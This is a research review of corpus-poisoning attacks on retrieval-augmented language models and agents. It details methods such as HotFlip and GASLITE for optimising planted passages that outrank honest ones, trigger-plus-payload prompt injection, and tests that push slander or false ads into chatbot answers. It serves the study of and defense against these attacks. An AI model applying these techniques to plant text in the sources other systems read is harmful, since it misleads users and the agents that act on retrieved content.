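# Adversarial manipulation of embedding similarity in retrieval-augmented agents

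## How embedding search ranks text and who can write to it

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of text for passages that seem relevant to a question, then gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then answer using text that was not in its training data, such as a company's expense rules or last week's clinical trial results. Many of these systems choose passages by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors.

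The collections that agents search often take in text from outsiders. Anyone who can add text can try to write a passage whose vector lies close to those of certain queries, so that the search component will rank it highly and pass it to the model. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, called this attack corpus poisoning and had open platforms such as Wikipedia and Reddit in mind. How far anyone can harden similarity ranking against such text remains an open question.

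### From a query to the top-k passages

A dense retriever embeds the query and the passages separately as vectors, then compares them. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built one whose design many later systems follow. It has two encoders, $E_Q$ for queries and $E_P$ for passages. Each is a copy of BERT, an early pretrained language model, and turns its text into a vector of 768 numbers. The score of a passage $p$ for a query $q$ is the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

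$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

A dot product grows when the vectors point in similar directions, but when it is positive it also grows with the length of either vector. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out, so that only the angle counts and the score always lies between −1 and 1:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top} v}{\lVert u\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity and the dot product are equal for vectors of length one. For other vectors, a passage can rank higher by dot product partly because its vector is longer, which gives an attacker another property to manipulate.

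The encoders never read the query and the passage together. This is a limitation, but it makes search fast because passages can be embedded in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues split English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, embedded them all and stored the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the system embeds only the question, then looks up the nearest vectors. The k highest-ranked passages are called the top-k. Karpukhin and colleagues give 20 to 100 as typical values of k, while studies of attacks on RAG more often use five or ten.

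Dense retrieval can also match text that shares few words with the query. "Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" gives the example of "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about the villain Sauron answers without using the phrase "bad guy". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the paper's retriever put a passage containing the answer in its top five for 65.2% of questions, compared with 42.9% for BM25, the standard keyword-matching formula.

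The encoders learn this from examples. Each one consists of a question, a relevant passage $p^+$ and several other passages $p^-_1, \dots, p^-_n$, and training lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

which falls as the relevant passage outscores the rest. This is contrastive training: it pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), it remains the dominant recipe. Nobody checks most of the "other" passages by hand. Karpukhin and colleagues mainly took passages that belonged to other questions in the same training batch, on the view that whatever lacks a label is "irrelevant by default". So the encoders learn to separate one ordinary passage from another. The loss has no term for whether a passage is true, and the training data contain no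 text that someone designed to score well.

Systems handle the top-k passages differently. In plain RAG, the language model writes an answer from the query, the passages and some fixed instructions. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer pipeline that splits documents into chunks before retrieval and then passes the retrieved chunks through a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and chunk together.

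An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools. It reasons, searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again, a cycle that *KidnapRAG* (2026) traces to an earlier agent design called ReAct. The user writes only the opening question, and the agent writes the later queries, which an attacker cannot directly control, as *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) points out. But each further search gives the agent another chance to retrieve planted text, a concern raised in *SoK* (2026), a review of agentic RAG. The stakes are also higher because an agent may retrieve tool descriptions and stored memories, as Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, and its output may be an action as well as an answer.

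### Similarity, relevance and truth

The retriever computes similarity as a number. Relevance is a judgement that a passage helps with the query, usually made by human annotators in benchmarks. Truth depends on whether the passage's claims match the facts. On ordinary text, similarity tracks relevance well enough to make dense retrieval useful, but the retriever learns this relationship, and it can fail to hold.

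Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, achieved high similarity scores with strings of punctuation and stray letters. The method changes one character at a time and keeps a change only if it raises the string's cosine similarity to the query. It also rejects any string that contains one of the query's words. For the query "Insomnia can be effectively treated with cognitive behavioral therapy", the widely used retriever E5 scored the best relevant passage at 0.854 and the gibberish at 0.914. Across five retrievers and seven datasets, the average score of such strings beat the average score of the highest-scoring relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations. The success rate on individual queries ranged from 19.1% to 99.2% across combinations. A reader would spot these strings at once, and strings made for one retriever seldom worked on another, so they are a poor model of a careful attacker. But they show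 that text can score higher than real evidence without having any content.

Relevant text can be false, and similarity scores are little help in detecting this. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) considers records that share most of their words but state different potencies for the cancer drug erlotinib (10, 20 or 50 nanomolar). Such documents have cosine similarities above 0.97 to one another. On a test with groups of four near-identical documents, embedding search put the right one first 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

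Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) ran a broader test in *Fact or Facsimile?*, comparing 12 retrieval models with the language models they were built from. Each model had to pick the one correct sentence out of four that differed in small details. The original language models mostly scored 60–70% and the retrievers 25–35%, where chance is 25%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the language models chose the sentence they rated most probable and the retrievers chose by cosine similarity. But a second experiment supports the result by showing that the best retriever had relied on wording. After GPT-4.1 reworded the correct sentences to look as unlike the query as possible, that retriever got only about 30% of its earlier successes right again.

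*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that retrieval systems "optimize for semantic relevance, not trustworthiness". Leaving the language model to judge whether the retrieved text is true is a fair division of labour, but it means that a false passage on the right topic enters the model's input on the same terms as a true one.

### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

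A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, powers and knowledge. The usual one for corpus poisoning is narrow. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot edit or delete anyone else's, and cannot alter the retriever, the language model or the user's query. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) also assumes the attacker cannot see the collection, since collections like Wikipedia change all the time. To reach the top k, a planted passage must beat the score of the k-th best honest passage. The attacker does not know that score, so they can only push similarity as high as possible.

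*ToxicRAG* acknowledges that a given system may not grant even this much access. A firm that indexes only documents from its own curated archive shuts out most would-be attackers before any ranking takes place, while a firm that indexes incoming email lets outsiders add text to the index.

Attackers also differ in what they know of the target queries, the ones for which they want their passage to appear. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels:

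- The attacker knows the exact queries, often just one.
- The attacker knows the topic. Someone who wants to smear the Harry Potter books can expect questions about Harry Potter and can collect or invent a sample, but cannot foresee how a particular user will phrase one.
- The attacker knows almost nothing, and aims at queries on anything from politics to finance with only a broad sample to go on.

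They regard an attacker who knows only the topic of the queries as the realistic case, because search-engine spammers already do something similar. Much of the earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the exact query.

An attacker who copies the exact query into a passage may still fail to get it retrieved. Ben-Tov and Sharif took a fixed malicious statement, filled the rest of the passage with the query text and added it to a collection of 8.8 million passages. The passage reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five copies of the bare query to collections of a few thousand documents, and a small dense retriever returned at least one copy every time. Their higher success rate is probably due largely to the smaller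 collections and the lack of a malicious statement to dilute the match.

Sung and colleagues also tested planted documents that contained only a few of the query's words, using 162 long scientific queries. Documents with two random words from the query (about a fifth of its significant words) reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and those with four words did so 89.5% of the time. That experiment used a hybrid of BM25 and an older vector method based on word counts. Both reward shared words, so the figures may not carry over to a neural retriever.

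The other kind of knowledge concerns the retriever. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the retriever's weights and can compute how each change of wording would move the passage's vector, which optimisation methods rely on. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but papers differ on what else the term implies. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the black-box attacker can send any text to the embedding model through a public interface and get its vector back. Tran and colleagues class this access as gray-box. In *Divide and Doubt* (2026), the black-box attacker sees no scores or rankings from the target retriever but may use public embedding models as substitutes. *ToxicRAG* calls its setting black-box but not "knowledge-free", because the attacker still knows the questions. A success rate for a "black-box" attack therefore means little unless the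 reader knows what information the attacker had.

Many retrievers are publicly available, so an attacker who learns which one a service uses can download the weights and gain white-box access. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted seven open-source models among the ten best performers at the time, and one small model had passed 300 million downloads by February 2025.

### Neighbouring attacks

Corpus poisoning plants a passage in the collection without changing the retriever. The passage takes effect once the system indexes it, and removing the passage removes the effect. Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, so the damage is in the model's weights. *Backdoor in the Loop* studies a related case in which a malicious provider supplies a tampered retriever. The victim runs it over a clean collection, so vetting documents would not help.

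Indirect prompt injection is easier to confuse with corpus poisoning because the two often occur together. It means hiding instructions in text that a language model will later read, in the hope that the model follows them. The term describes the text's effect once the model reads it, whereas corpus poisoning concerns how the text reaches the model. A planted passage with a false date poisons the corpus without containing any instructions, and an email with hidden instructions doesn't need to rank well in a search if the user opens it and asks for a summary.

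Injected text needs to be optimised for retrieval when the system has to find it by search. Chang and colleagues placed malicious instructions in 11 standard test collections and ran natural queries against them. Without optimisation, the search never retrieved the instructions. Many earlier studies missed this obstacle because they gave the malicious text directly to the model. Chang and colleagues therefore split the planted text into a trigger, which serves only to raise similarity to the query, and a payload, which contains the instructions. An attacker can attach any payload to the trigger.

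*RAGuard* (2026), a defense against planted falsehoods, excludes two other attacks from its scope: injected instructions and retrieval jamming, in which the attacker floods the collection with irrelevant passages to crowd out the useful ones. A defense that looks for contradictions between passages would not necessarily detect either attack.

### Measuring success

The poisoning rate is the share of the collection that the attacker wrote. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, ten passages among 8.8 million gave a rate of about 0.0001%. In one of Sung and colleagues' collections, five documents gave a rate of 0.10%, roughly a thousand times higher with half as many documents. The rate alone is a weak measure of danger, because an attacker with one target query has only a handful of top-k places to fill. The number of planted passages per target query is often more useful.

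The retrieval success rate is the share of target queries with at least one adversarial passage in the top-k. With $Q$ for the set of target queries and $A$ for the planted passages,

$$\text{retrieval success rate} = \frac{\left|\{\, q \in Q : \text{Top-}k(q) \cap A \neq \varnothing \,\}\right|}{|Q|}$$

Zhong and colleagues call this measure the "top-k attack success rate", Ben-Tov and Sharif call it "appeared@k", and Sung and colleagues call it "target exposure". It can rise but not fall as k grows, so figures for different k are not comparable.

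The answer success rate is the share of target queries for which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. This rate depends on how responses are scored. *Divide and Doubt* requires the attacker's answer to be present and the true answer to be absent, so a response that mentions both counts as a failure.

An attack can succeed at retrieval but fail to change the answer. For example, a planted passage stating that Sydney is the capital of Australia may rank first when a user asks for the capital, yet the model still answers "Canberra". *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a test on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, in which a standard RAG setup received only the misconception as context and still answered 15% of the questions correctly. Retrieval success was 100% by construction, but the model gave the false answer to at most 85%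 of the questions, and possibly fewer, because the other responses may include refusals and unrelated mistakes. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) proposes testing only questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval, which makes it easier to attribute a wrong answer to the passage.

A planted passage can also be filtered out after the first ranking, before it reaches the model. Nie and colleagues ran an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG against GPT-4o on Natural Questions. The attack's answer success rate was 88% when the retriever fed the model directly, and 13% once they added chunking and a reranker. They attribute the drop to chunking, which left some planted documents no longer matching the query, and to the reranker, which moved others down the ranking. If so, the 13% is not evidence that GPT-4o resists planted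 text when it receives it.

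## Optimising a passage to match many queries

An attacker who has only a sample of the target queries needs a passage that also ranks highly for queries outside the sample. The main methods find the point in embedding space that best matches the whole sample, then search for a text whose embedding is close to that point.

### One target for many queries

Let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the sample queries and $a$ the adversarial passage. The attacker would like $a$ to reach the top-k for as many of these queries as possible. Since the attacker cannot see the scores that $a$ has to beat, Ben-Tov and Sharif maximise the average similarity between the passage and the queries, as Zhong and colleagues had done before them. Because the dot product is linear, the average can move inside it:

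$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_Q(q_i)^{\top} E_P(a) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_Q(q_i)\right)^{\top} E_P(a) = \bar{q}^{\top} E_P(a)$$

So the attacker can average the query embeddings once and then optimise the passage against their mean, $\bar{q}$, however many queries the sample contains. The same holds for cosine similarity if every vector is first scaled to length one.

A two-dimensional example shows when one passage can outrank the honest passages for two queries. Suppose the queries are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and the best honest passage for each has a cosine similarity of 0.80. The mean of the queries points midway between them, 30 degrees from each. A passage in that direction has a cosine of about 0.87 with both queries, so it outranks the honest passages for both. If the queries are 120 degrees apart, the midway direction is 60 degrees from each and the cosine is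 only 0.50, so the passage ranks below them for both. With honest passages at 0.80, one passage can win both queries only if they are less than about 74 degrees apart, and at wider angles the attacker needs two passages.

The 120-degree case also shows a weakness in the objective. Maximising the average cosine favours the midway passage, which is retrieved for neither query, over a passage placed exactly on the first query, which would be retrieved for that query. The midway passage averages 0.50, while the other passage has a cosine of 1 with the first query and −0.50 with the second, for an average of 0.25.

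For unit vectors, the highest average cosine a passage can reach equals the length of the mean query $\bar{q}$, which is 0.87 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Queries that point in similar directions have a long mean, while scattered queries partly cancel out and have a short one. The average is therefore a reasonable objective when the queries share a topic, but a poor one when they cover many topics. Ben-Tov and Sharif checked this for single topics and found that the average similarity rose during optimisation along with the share of unseen queries for which the passage was retrieved.

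### From a vector to a text

The mean is easy to compute, but the attacker has to submit text, which consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The attacker can replace one token with another but can't adjust a token slightly. There are also too many possible passages to try them all. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, calculate that a passage of only 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 has about $10^{135}$ possible forms. Ordinary gradient methods, which adjust numbers a little at a time, can find ideal embeddings for the tokens, but those embeddings usually don't correspond to real tokens.

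HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers, uses gradients only to decide which token swaps are worth trying. Zhong and colleagues adapted it to retrieval. They start with a random passage from the collection and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a token position $i$ at random and compute $g_i$, the gradient of the passage's similarity to the target with respect to the embedding of the token there. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to that embedding would raise the similarity fastest.
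2. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, estimate how much the similarity would change if $v$ replaced the current token $t_i$.
3. Take the most promising tokens, for instance the top 100, put each into the passage in turn and run the encoder to get the exact similarity.
4. Keep the best of these swaps if it improves on the current passage. Otherwise leave the passage alone.

The estimate in step 2 is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the similarity as if it changed along a straight line:

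$$\Delta_v \approx (e_v - e_{t_i})^{\top} g_i$$

Here $e_v$ and $e_{t_i}$ are the embeddings of single tokens at the encoder's input, not the embedding of the whole passage. If the gradient were (0.02, −0.01) and a swap would move the token's embedding by (3, 1), the estimated gain would be 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the entire vocabulary, which takes far less computation than running the encoder on 30,000 versions of the passage.

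The exact check is necessary because replacing a whole token is a large change, and the straight-line estimate is reliable only for small ones. Su and colleagues found that the estimate ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time, but in the top ten 58% of the time. A long list of the top-ranked swaps is therefore likely to include a good one.

### Dividing the queries among several passages

When the queries are too scattered for one passage to match, the attacker can write several and assign each a share of the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best division is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always finds it. Like Zhong and colleagues, they instead use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with one provisional centre per passage and assigns each query to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of its queries and repeats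 both steps until the groups stop changing.

The attacker then runs the token search once for each group, with that group's mean as the target. In the 120-degree example, using two passages would put each query in its own group, and each passage could reach a cosine of up to 1 with its query. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of passages, although the runs are independent and can be done in parallel.

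Ben-Tov and Sharif compared k-means with several alternatives and found it the best overall. A greedy method did slightly better against some retrievers when the attacker had fewer than 100 passages, but it required the attacker to know how the collection's legitimate passages scored, which their threat model rules out.

### The first results and a rerun

Zhong and colleagues published the first broad test of this approach in 2023. They optimised 50-token passages on training queries, planted them in the collection and measured how often at least one reached the top 20 results for queries not used in the attack. A single passage did so for 84.2% of the Natural Questions test queries against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled question-passage pairs, but for 0.0% against DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack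 succeeded on at least half of the queries against every retriever in the main experiment.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* and confirmed most of the findings. The table gives top-20 retrieval success rates on Natural Questions from both studies.

| Retriever | Planted passages | Zhong and colleagues | Li and colleagues' rerun |
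|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 1 | 84.2% | 80.1% |
| Contriever | 50 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 1 | 0.5% | 48.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 50 | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DPR | 50 | 18.8% | 7.0% |

The large discrepancy is for a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and real search queries. Li and colleagues suspect that the original 0.5% was a typing error, but had received no reply from the original team. If the rerun is right, the extra training protected Contriever much less than the 2023 figures indicated.

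The attack was easier because these passages did not have to convey a message. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the opening words as a conspiracy-theory slogan and optimised only the rest, the success rate against Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. However, the passages could work outside the collection they were optimised on. With fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 94.1% of the queries in a finance test set, using the same retriever. None of the passages reached the top 20 under the keyword formula BM25.

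The original attack computed a gradient for each query-passage pair and took about four hours to produce one passage on a data-centre graphics processor. Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes on the same hardware by averaging the query embeddings first, which reduces the computation without changing the objective, as the algebra above shows. Success rates were broadly similar, though single passages were unreliable. Against Contriever, the faster version averaged 73.1%, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points across five random starts.

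In the same study, Li and colleagues tried an attack that used no sample queries. They clustered the collection's own passages and aimed planted passages at the mean of each cluster. Adding planted passages equal to 0.01% of the collection gave a success rate above 80% against both versions of Contriever on two small collections (about one planted passage among 8,674 and six among 57,638). The attack had little effect on DPR. The attacker doesn't need to know what users ask, but does need to read some of the collection, perhaps by running searches and saving the results.

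### How GASLITE improves the search

Ben-Tov and Sharif thought that such tests did not reliably show how bad the worst case could be. The optimisers were basic, and many studies relied on Contriever, which turned out to be unusually easy to attack. Their method, GASLITE, keeps HotFlip's cycle of computing a gradient, using it to shortlist token substitutions, and checking the shortlist exactly, but changes three things.

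The first change is that GASLITE makes many swaps for each gradient, whereas HotFlip changes at most one token before computing a new one. After computing a gradient, GASLITE visits 20 random positions, keeping the best of up to 128 candidate tokens at each position before moving to the next.

GASLITE also averages the gradient over 50 copies of the text, each with one random token changed. The gradient at a single text predicts how similarity changes only for very small edits, and swapping a token is a larger edit. Averaging over nearby texts produces a better shortlist of candidate swaps.

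The third change addresses a problem that earlier work had neglected. The search operates on tokens, but the attacker submits text, which the retriever splits into tokens again. If the search selects the adjacent fragments "no" and "where", the submitted text will contain "nowhere", which the retriever may encode as one token with a different embedding, losing the optimised similarity. GASLITE discards any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the 2023 attack often failed this test, which was the main reason for its weak results in their comparison.

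They measured each change's contribution by removing one at a time, using a single topic and a single retriever. The full method reached the top ten for 84.6% of the sample queries. The rate was 80.7% with one swap per gradient, 74.4% without the conversion check and 71.2% without gradient averaging. When they removed gradient averaging and also compared the passage with every query separately, the rate fell to 7.2%, mainly because the search became so slow. They acknowledge that their code was written with the mean query in mind, which may exaggerate that last drop, but the speed-up that Li and colleagues measured also suggests that using the mean query helps.

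Each passage consists of the attacker's fixed message followed by a 100-token trigger. The message comes first so that a reader sees it before the trigger, which is mostly gibberish unless the attacker requires it to be fluent. Generating one passage took a little under an hour on a consumer graphics card.

### From one query to all queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on nine retrievers, using the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. The results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about the queries.

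An attacker who knows the exact query can reliably get a planted passage retrieved. In a test of 50 queries, with one passage for each, the planted passage ranked first every time on all nine retrievers. The 2023 attack had reached the top ten for 27% to 100% of the same queries, depending on the retriever.

They tested the more realistic attacker, who knows only the topic, on eight topics: Harry Potter, iPhones, vaccines, sandwiches, flowers, mortgages, Boston and golf. The attack used half of the MS MARCO queries on each topic, and they measured success on the other half. With ten planted passages, the average top-ten success rate ranged from 26.5% on the most resistant retriever to 100% on Contriever, and it exceeded 50% on six of the nine retrievers. On every retriever, nearly every query had a planted passage in its top 100, which matters for systems that retrieve a long list and rerank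 it.

Simpler methods did badly at this task. For Harry Potter queries on the retriever E5, passages filled with sample queries had a success rate of 5%, against 81% for GASLITE. A language model's summary of the top-ranked honest passages reached 18%, but writing one requires access to the search results. Knowing some of the real queries helped but was not essential, since roughly 250 queries written by a language model sometimes worked about as well.

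People repeat popular questions, so the unseen half of the queries may closely resemble the half that the attacker saw. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore measured success on the 30% of unseen queries that were least like anything in the sample. It fell from 72% to 59% for mortgages and from 64% to 57% for iPhones, so familiar questions explain some of the attack's success but not most of it.

An attacker with no particular topic faces a much harder task. Given a sample of 25,000 varied queries and a limit of 100 passages, GASLITE reached the top ten for fewer than 20% of unseen queries on seven of the nine retrievers. The exceptions were the two versions of Contriever. A single passage had almost no effect on most retrievers, as the 120-degree example suggests.

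Weak results like these could arise because no small set of points in the embedding space is close enough to so many different queries, or because such points exist but the search fails to find text whose embeddings match them. To test which, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a "perfect" attack, which inserts the mean vectors directly into the index instead of text. The table shows top-ten success on varied queries with 100 planted passages or vectors.

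| Retriever | GASLITE passages | Mean vectors inserted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Arctic | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| MiniLM | 0.9% | 1.3% |

MiniLM resists the attack because of how its queries are spread out. Even ideal vectors reach almost none of them, so better optimisation of the text would gain the attacker very little without a larger budget or a better way of dividing the queries. For Arctic and E5, suitable vectors exist but matching text is hard to find, so the attack's low scores against them could rise sharply if search methods improve. On single topics, GASLITE already achieved most of what the simulated attack did, which leaves less room for improvement.

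The simulated attack is a reference point rather than a strict upper limit, because the mean is only a proxy for the attacker's real goal and k-means may not find the best groups. For retrievers that use the dot product, the simulation also caps the length of inserted vectors near the top of the range for honest passages, but real text can exceed that cap.

### Two tests in fuller settings

Benchmarks leave out much of what happens to a document in a working system, so Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked OpenWebUI, a popular open-source chat application that can answer questions from a user's own files. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books, kept the default settings and used GPT-4o-mini as the language model. They then took ten passages they had already made for their MS MARCO experiment and inserted them at random places in the first book. Each passage carried the message that Harry is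 self-absorbed and does not deserve his fame. The application split the books into chunks as usual, so a planted passage often shared a chunk with genuine text from the novel.

They asked 20 questions, written by GPT-4, about Harry's character. Planted text was among the three retrieved chunks for 13 questions (65%), compared with one (5%) when they inserted the message without triggers. The answer was negative about Harry for seven questions (35%), compared with none for the message without triggers. So in at least six cases, the model received the planted text but did not answer negatively about Harry.

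The test shows that an attacker can prepare passages on public data and reuse them in a system with different documents and questions. However, the test was small, and its setting helped the attacker. Questions such as whether Harry is egotistic are close to the planted message, and seven novels supply far fewer competing chunks than 8.8 million web passages. These conditions probably help explain why the attack did so well with MiniLM, which is the application's default retriever and one of the more resistant in the benchmark.

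In the second test, the attack had to compete with many passages about real phones. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and wrote an advertisement that calls it the best phone around, then says that it deletes the owner's most important photos. They added 200 passages promoting real brands to MS MARCO and generated 150 questions that a buyer might ask, half of which they used to optimise the attack. With ten plain copies of the advertisement in the collection, the brand appeared in the top ten results for 0% of the remaining questions. With ten optimised versions, it appeared for 76.2%. Apple's products appeared for 75.0%, helped by about 115,000 passages that mention them.

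The advertisement's content was absurd in both conditions, so the trigger accounts for the whole difference. The test measured only the ranking, and a person or a language model reading the results might well reject a phone that deletes photos.

### Other ways to search

HotFlip picks positions at random, so it can waste effort by returning to one where it has just failed to find an improvement. Su and colleagues proposed approximate greedy gradient descent, which draws its shortlist of token swaps from every position at once. For a passage of 30 tokens and a shortlist of 150 swaps, it takes the five most promising tokens at each position, where HotFlip would take 150 at a single position. If none of them helps, it moves on to the next five at each position. In their tests, this shortlist contained the best available swap more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's.

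Better shortlists helped a great deal against some retrievers and hardly at all against others. With one planted passage on Natural Questions, the success rate rose from 65.7% to 80.9% against the ANCE retriever, but only from 2.0% to 2.2% against DPR. These rates are not comparable with the 2023 results, because Su and colleagues searched a sample of only 10,000 passages, where a planted passage competes with far fewer others. Their most telling comparison may be with a control that chose candidate swaps at random instead of using the gradient. It still reached 80.2% against Contriever, so a high score against that retriever is weak evidence that an optimiser is good.

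Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, alter a document's embeddings instead of searching token by token. They first train a model to reconstruct text from a retriever's output embeddings, one for each token. It recovered about 99% of tokens on a collection not seen in training. They then train a small network to alter a real document's embeddings so that they stay close to the originals but the reconstructed text uses different words. The result is a nonsensical document that ranks roughly where the real one does. Because the attack targets an existing document, the attacker doesn't need any sample queries.

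This took about two minutes per document, roughly a quarter of the time that the accelerated HotFlip needed on the same hardware. The text was also much more probable under a language model, though still nonsense. Li, Lupart and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable in effectiveness, which is fair for the top 50, but HotFlip had the higher top-ten rate on all six datasets, for example 77.3% against 49.0% on Natural Questions. Their attack pushes useful documents down the ranking but has no slot for a message, so an attacker who wants to spread a claim would have to adapt it.

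All of these methods use the retriever's weights, and passages made for one retriever rarely work on another. When Li and colleagues reran the 2023 attack, they tested HotFlip passages on retrievers other than the one used to make them, and most success rates were 0.0%. GASLITE passages transferred mainly between closely related models. Keeping the retriever secret therefore gives some protection against these attacks, as long as the attacker cannot guess which one it is or query it.

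*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) found that newer retrievers built on large language models withstood white-box poisoning better than older encoders did. But GASLITE still put a passage in the top ten for every single query tested on two such retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding and Stella. On the eight topics, it averaged 43.0% against Qwen3-Embedding and 20.3% against Stella.

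An attacker does not always need the model's weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used *TROPT*, a toolkit for reusing text optimisers across different kinds of model, to apply a method designed to jailbreak chatbots to a retriever. The method needs only the model's outputs, and it worked against OpenAI's proprietary embedding model.

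## Why some embedding spaces are easier to exploit

With one planted passage per topic, the GASLITE attack reached the top ten results for an average of 5.0% of queries on the most resistant of nine retrievers and 99.9% on Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif link high attack success to the similarity measure, the geometry of the embedding space and the breadth of the target queries, but leave open whether any of these is a cause. Retrievers also differ in training data, size and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one property. Experiments that change one property and keep the rest fixed give better evidence, but few exist.

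### Vector length

The dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity multiplied by both their lengths. If the query vector has length 1, a passage vector with a cosine of 0.6 and a length of 2 scores 1.2, while a passage vector of length 1 scores at most 1, even if it points in the same direction as the query. If an attacker could lengthen a vector without limit, any passage with a positive cosine would eventually outrank every legitimate one. Cosine similarity prevents this because it ignores vector length.

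An attacker can exploit this with real text. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, the query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name" scored 2.36 against itself under the version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO. The highest-scoring benign passage, which names the horse, scored 1.97, and the planted passage scored 4.29. Under cosine similarity, the planted passage could not have scored higher than the query itself.

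Dot-product retrievers were more vulnerable on average, but the two versions of Contriever account for much of the difference. With ten passages per topic, GASLITE's success rate was 99.9% or more on both of them. It was 61.0% and 55.6% on the other two dot-product retrievers, ANCE and mMPNet, well within the range of 26.5% to 79.0% for the five cosine retrievers. mMPNet and aMPNet are the closest to a matched pair because they share a base model. GASLITE's success rate was 55.6% on mMPNet, which uses dot product, and 26.5% on aMPNet, which uses cosine, but their training also differed.

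Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the role of vector length more directly by adding a penalty for long vectors to GASLITE, then discarding any adversarial passage whose vector was longer than that of any genuine passage. Against the MS MARCO version of Contriever, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to 9.6%. A better-tuned penalty might have kept the rate higher, but the size of the drop suggests that vector length explains most of this retriever's weakness to topic attacks.

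Some attacks succeed without exploiting vector length. Gupta scored all retrievers, including Contriever, by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and optimised gibberish still outscored the best relevant passage for 67.2% to 99.0% of queries, depending on the collection. Contriever no longer stood out, however, and E5 was more vulnerable on six of the seven collections.

Many studies tested their attacks mainly on Contriever, and those attacks may fail on other retrievers. A single passage filled with sample queries reached the top ten for 16.4% of unseen topic queries on Contriever and 0.0% on the other eight retrievers. A defense that detects only unusually long vectors may also look more useful than it is when tested on Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that Contriever is also vulnerable because it was not trained on MS MARCO queries. That cannot be the main reason for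 its weakness to topic attacks, since a single passage still succeeded 99.2% of the time against the version trained on those queries.

### Narrow cones

Anisotropy is the crowding of embeddings into a narrow cone. A common measure is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen texts $x$ and $y$:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(E(x), E(y))\right]$$

If the vectors point evenly in all directions, $A$ is zero, and with 768 dimensions the cosine of a typical pair differs from zero by about 0.04. E5's vectors are far from evenly spread. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-query test, a malicious statement had an average cosine of 0.685 with unrelated queries under E5, compared with 0.016 under MiniLM.

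A narrow cone raises the scores of honest passages too, so it is not obvious why it should help an attacker. A simplified model shows why. Suppose each text's unit vector combines a direction $m$ shared by all texts with an individual direction $w$, perpendicular to $m$, that carries the text's meaning:

$$v = \sqrt{A}\, m + \sqrt{1-A}\, w$$

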